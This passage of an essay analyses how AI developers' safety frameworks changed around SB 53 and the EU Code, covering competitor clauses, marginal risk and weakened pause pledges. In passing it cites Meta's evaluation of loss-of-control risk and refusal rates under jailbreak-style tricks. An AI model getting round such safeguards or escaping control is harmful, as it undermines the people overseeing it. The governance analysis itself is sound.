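All three of xAI's revisions fell close to a legal date. The first came 18 days after the European duties began, the second in the month before SB 53 took effect, and the third, in June 2026, within about two months of the date when European fines became possible. But xAI had promised the first revision for May 2025 and was late with it, and the third came just before the launch of Grok 4.5, which could explain it as well as the law could.

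If European law did prompt xAI's August 2025 framework, it did not make the framework stricter. In that version, xAI removed most of its thresholds and changed firm promises to statements of what it "may" do. The public text is an imperfect guide, though, because xAI could have given the AI Office a fuller version.

Meta's revision is better evidence that the law affected the content. *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI*, Meta's announcement of 8 April 2026, called the new framework "significantly updated and more rigorous". In the document itself, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, several passages closely match SB 53:

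- Meta will regularly assess catastrophic risk from its internal use of models and, as appropriate, send summaries to "relevant authorities". SB 53 requires such summaries for California's emergency services office.
- Staff may report any "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" arising from catastrophic risk. SB 53 uses the same phrase in its protection for whistleblowers.
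- Meta will review the framework at least once a year, as the statute requires.
- If Meta redacts a safety report, it will explain why as far as it safely can, which is also a statutory duty.

Meta is unlikely to have arrived at the whistleblower wording independently. But the law does not explain the whole revision. Meta announced the revision together with a safety report on its new model, Muse Spark, and would have needed to update its framework from early 2025 anyway.

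The new version is also more detailed than the law demands. Meta added loss of control to the cyber, chemical and biological risks it already covered. For hacking, it tests a model on simple challenges and gives it ten attempts at each. If the model reaches a 75% chance of succeeding at least once in any category, Meta provisionally rates it "high" risk and holds back that deployment until harder tests are complete. If *p* is the chance of success on one attempt, and the attempts are independent, the trigger is

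1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰ = 0.75, which gives *p* ≈ 0.13

A model that solves such a challenge about one time in eight would therefore trigger the harder tests, which makes the rule cautious. Meta's example of an acceptable biology safeguard is much less reassuring. It requires a model to refuse or safely answer at least 80% of requests in a test of dangerous biology, but only 40% when testers use typical tricks to get around the safeguards.

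Developers with legal duties seem to have revised their frameworks more. While scoring the twelve frameworks, Stelling and colleagues recorded revisions by only xAI and Google DeepMind, and Anthropic released its third version as they finished. Both laws cover all three companies. The Future of Life Institute found that all five companies on its index that had frameworks published fuller versions as the American and European deadlines approached.

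That comparison does not isolate the effect of the law. The size limits cover the companies that train the most capable models, and those companies have the most reason to revise their frameworks anyway. Anthropic rewrote its policy in October 2024, Google DeepMind in February 2025 and OpenAI in April 2025, before any of these duties began. Amazon and Microsoft signed the Code, yet Stelling and colleagues recorded no revision by either. Their existing frameworks may already have been adequate, or the two companies may have met the Code's requirements in non-public documents.

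### Frameworks that only regulators see

Under the Code, companies give their full framework to the AI Office but publish a summary only as far as needed to deal with the risks, so the public may never see the full document. Mistral has signed the Code but published no full framework, and it may have filed one with the AI Office. If so, it would be wrong to say that Mistral has no plan, though it has still broken its Seoul promise to publish one.

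Some companies also keep their legal documents separate from their voluntary ones. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is voluntary, and the company covers SB 53 and other legal requirements that go further in separate compliance documents. A reader who compares only versions of the policy may therefore miss duties that Anthropic still has by law. Although Anthropic weakened its pause pledge, a signatory of the Code must still judge a model's risk acceptable before going ahead, whatever its voluntary policy allows.

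### Voluntary practice turned into law

The laws drew on voluntary practice. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes the voluntary frameworks as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. The texts support this, as the Code's requirement for at least one tier that a model has not reached closely resembles Anthropic's 2023 promise to define its level 4 measures before any model reached level 3.

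SB 53 goes further and requires a company to describe how it incorporates "industry-consensus best practices" into its framework. If the leading developers and the Frontier Model Forum establish such a consensus, a company like xAI has to address it even though it never joined the Forum. Legislation can therefore spread practices from one developer to another. DiMaggio and Powell would call this coercive pressure, but the practices still come from the companies that adopted them first.

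The law therefore weakens the case for crediting voluntary imitation with everything second-tier developers added after mid-2025, but it isn't evidence against diffusion itself. Meta probably took its internal-use reports from the statute. It probably also borrowed from OpenAI, because its new framework promises a "model spec", a document that sets out how a model should behave. OpenAI had already published a document under that name, and neither law requires the name. Meta's term "preparedness reports" also echoes the title of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, though OpenAI gives its own reports other names.

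### Permission to relax if rivals do

The idea that a developer might proceed because of its rivals dates from the first frameworks. METR's 2023 proposal included an escape clause for this, and Anthropic wrote a narrow one the same month. Later versions made these clauses easier to use.

| Date | Company | What it allowed |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic | Loosening its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe |
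| Probably October 2024 | Anthropic | Lowering its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent ones |
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind | Making its use of its own protocols depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones |
| February 2025 | Meta | Applying its thresholds only to a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Adjusting its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
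| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | Citing the small risk a model adds to that of rival models when deciding to deploy |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Following its strictest recommendations only when it leads or can be confident that rivals are following them too |

The companies set different conditions for relaxing their safeguards in response to a rival. Anthropic argued in the second version of its policy that if a rival was already endangering the world, "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". It promised that if it relaxed its safeguards for that reason, it would acknowledge the overall danger and press the American government to regulate. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.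 DeepMind's 2025 texts had no comparable list of steps.

DeepMind's framework also became vaguer between its second and third versions, as a comparison by Stelling and colleagues showed. The second version gave a doubling of the pace of AI research as an example of dangerous acceleration, but the third gave no figure. The third version also merged two hacking thresholds into one and replaced the names of three internal councils that would review safety decisions with a reference to an "appropriate governance function".

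Marginal risk is the risk that one company's model adds to the risk already posed by other companies' models. Suppose five companies offer models that would help an attacker equally well, and an attacker refused by one turns to another. If only one company improves its safeguards, the attacker loses nothing, so each company's marginal risk is close to zero. All five can honestly report a negligible marginal risk while the public bears the full risk from their models. That risk would fall sharply if all five improved their safeguards together.

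This is why Stelling and colleagues worry that relative standards could weaken safeguards across the industry. A company that lowers its safeguards also lowers the baseline against which the others measure themselves. They also report the Frontier Model Forum's opposing argument that fixed thresholds could disadvantage a careful company if its competitors proceed with weaker safeguards. Both points are sound. A company that pauses alone may achieve little, but a rule that excuses every company whose rivals are careless gives no company a reason to strengthen its safeguards first.

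According to METR, the European Code's security requirements do not apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. Protecting the weaker model's weights would achieve little, but the exemption means that one developer, by releasing a stronger open model, can end another's legal duty to protect its weights.

### Anthropic's rewrite and the charge against it

The third version of Anthropic's framework took effect on 24 February 2026. PC Gamer quoted the original commitment, which required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures could not keep up. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic commits to the first but says it cannot commit to the second on its own.

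Anthropic's one remaining promise to delay applies if it has or will soon have a model that could largely automate AI research, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It would then delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. In other cases it would "strongly consider" pausing.

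Anthropic called this a collective action problem. Like METR in 2023, it feared that if a careful developer paused, careless ones would set the pace. It added that the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for. In a statement reported by Firstpost, it cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

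The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic stands to gain from it commercially and judges for itself whether a rival is close behind. The new policy has some protection against abuse. If marginal risk plays a major part in a decision to proceed, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report. The report must also compare Anthropic's models and safeguards with those of its rivals and describe what the company did to warn the public. Outsiders can check that Anthropic has published this analysis, but will find it hard to check the secret parts of the comparison.

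The Future of Life Institute reported in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally. According to Axios, the institute's reviewers accused the companies of "moving the goalposts". One reviewer said Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Anthropic's example may well have made it easier for others to retreat, but it cannot have caused the clauses that DeepMind and OpenAI wrote a year earlier.

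Stelling and colleagues note that Anthropic explained its revisions extensively in public, whereas they found no clear justification for those by xAI and Google DeepMind. An explanation doesn't restore the original promise, but it lets readers judge whether a company has learned something or merely given up a commitment.

SB 53 probably did not cause the retreat, even though it penalises companies for breaking their own frameworks. DeepMind added its first competitor clause, and OpenAI added its own, before California passed the law in September 2025. Anthropic rewrote its voluntary policy eight weeks after the law took effect, but it keeps its SB 53 documents separate, so a wish to avoid fines would not explain why it weakened the policy.

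By mid-2026, leading developers were supporting a different kind of pause. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, every such call was conditional on well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time under terms that outsiders could verify. No company offered to stop first, and none of the proposals defined what would trigger or end a pause.

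### Whether second-tier developers copied the retreat

In December 2025 METR found conditions for halting development in the frameworks of Magic, Meta, G42, Microsoft and Nvidia, five of the nine second-tier publishers, but not in those of Amazon, Cohere, Naver or xAI. These last four had never promised to stop developing a model, so they had not copied a retreat from such a pledge. Amazon, Naver and xAI had conditions for halting a release, which is a less demanding promise because the company can keep the model and continue improving it. Cohere had neither kind of condition.

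The competitor clauses also came mostly from the leaders. Among second-tier developers, Stelling and colleagues name only Meta as measuring its risk against what others offer. One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers attributed conditional promises to "all the developers", but only five of the nine companies on the institute's index had frameworks to examine.

Meta is the only second-tier developer documented to have weakened its framework. Meta's 2025 *Frontier AI Framework* committed the company to "stop development" if a model reached the critical threshold and Meta could not mitigate the risk. The 2026 version replaced this commitment with the heading "Develop with Mitigations". It also replaced a rule limiting access to such a model to a small number of experts with a promise of "heightened access controls". Both versions give Meta considerable discretion by limiting protection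 of the weights to what is "commercially practicable".

The change is smaller than the new heading suggests. Elsewhere in the document, Meta says it will continue developing a critical model only if it has completed its risk assessments and shown that its safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower. Following this condition would still require Meta to stop until the safeguards worked. But Meta has dropped the plain statement that it will stop, which outsiders could easily hold it to, and its own executives will interpret the condition that remains.

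Meta also moved away from measuring its models against rivals'. Its 2025 thresholds applied only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a model no more dangerous than a competitor's might never have met them. Under the 2026 version, a model is high risk if its deployment could "substantially contribute" to a catastrophe. For hacking, Meta compares the cost and time of an attack with what would be possible without frontier AI, rather than with what other companies' models already allow. The uniqueness test remains only as one of two ways a model can reach the critical level.

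Meta probably did not copy Anthropic, although its revision came six weeks after Anthropic's. Meta can hardly have written so long a document from scratch in that time, and it did not adopt Anthropic's argument about collective action or its promises that depend on competitors. Meta more likely reached a weaker pause pledge on its own, or felt freer to publish one once Anthropic had taken the criticism.

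Magic, G42, Microsoft and Nvidia had their conditions for halting development in place at the end of 2025. This is weak evidence that they are more committed than Anthropic, because a company whose models are far below its thresholds can keep such a promise without having to halt anything. The leaders weakened their promises as their models approached the thresholds. If Microsoft or Nvidia trains a model above California's limit and then withdraws its promise, it will have to publish the change and its reasons within 30 days.
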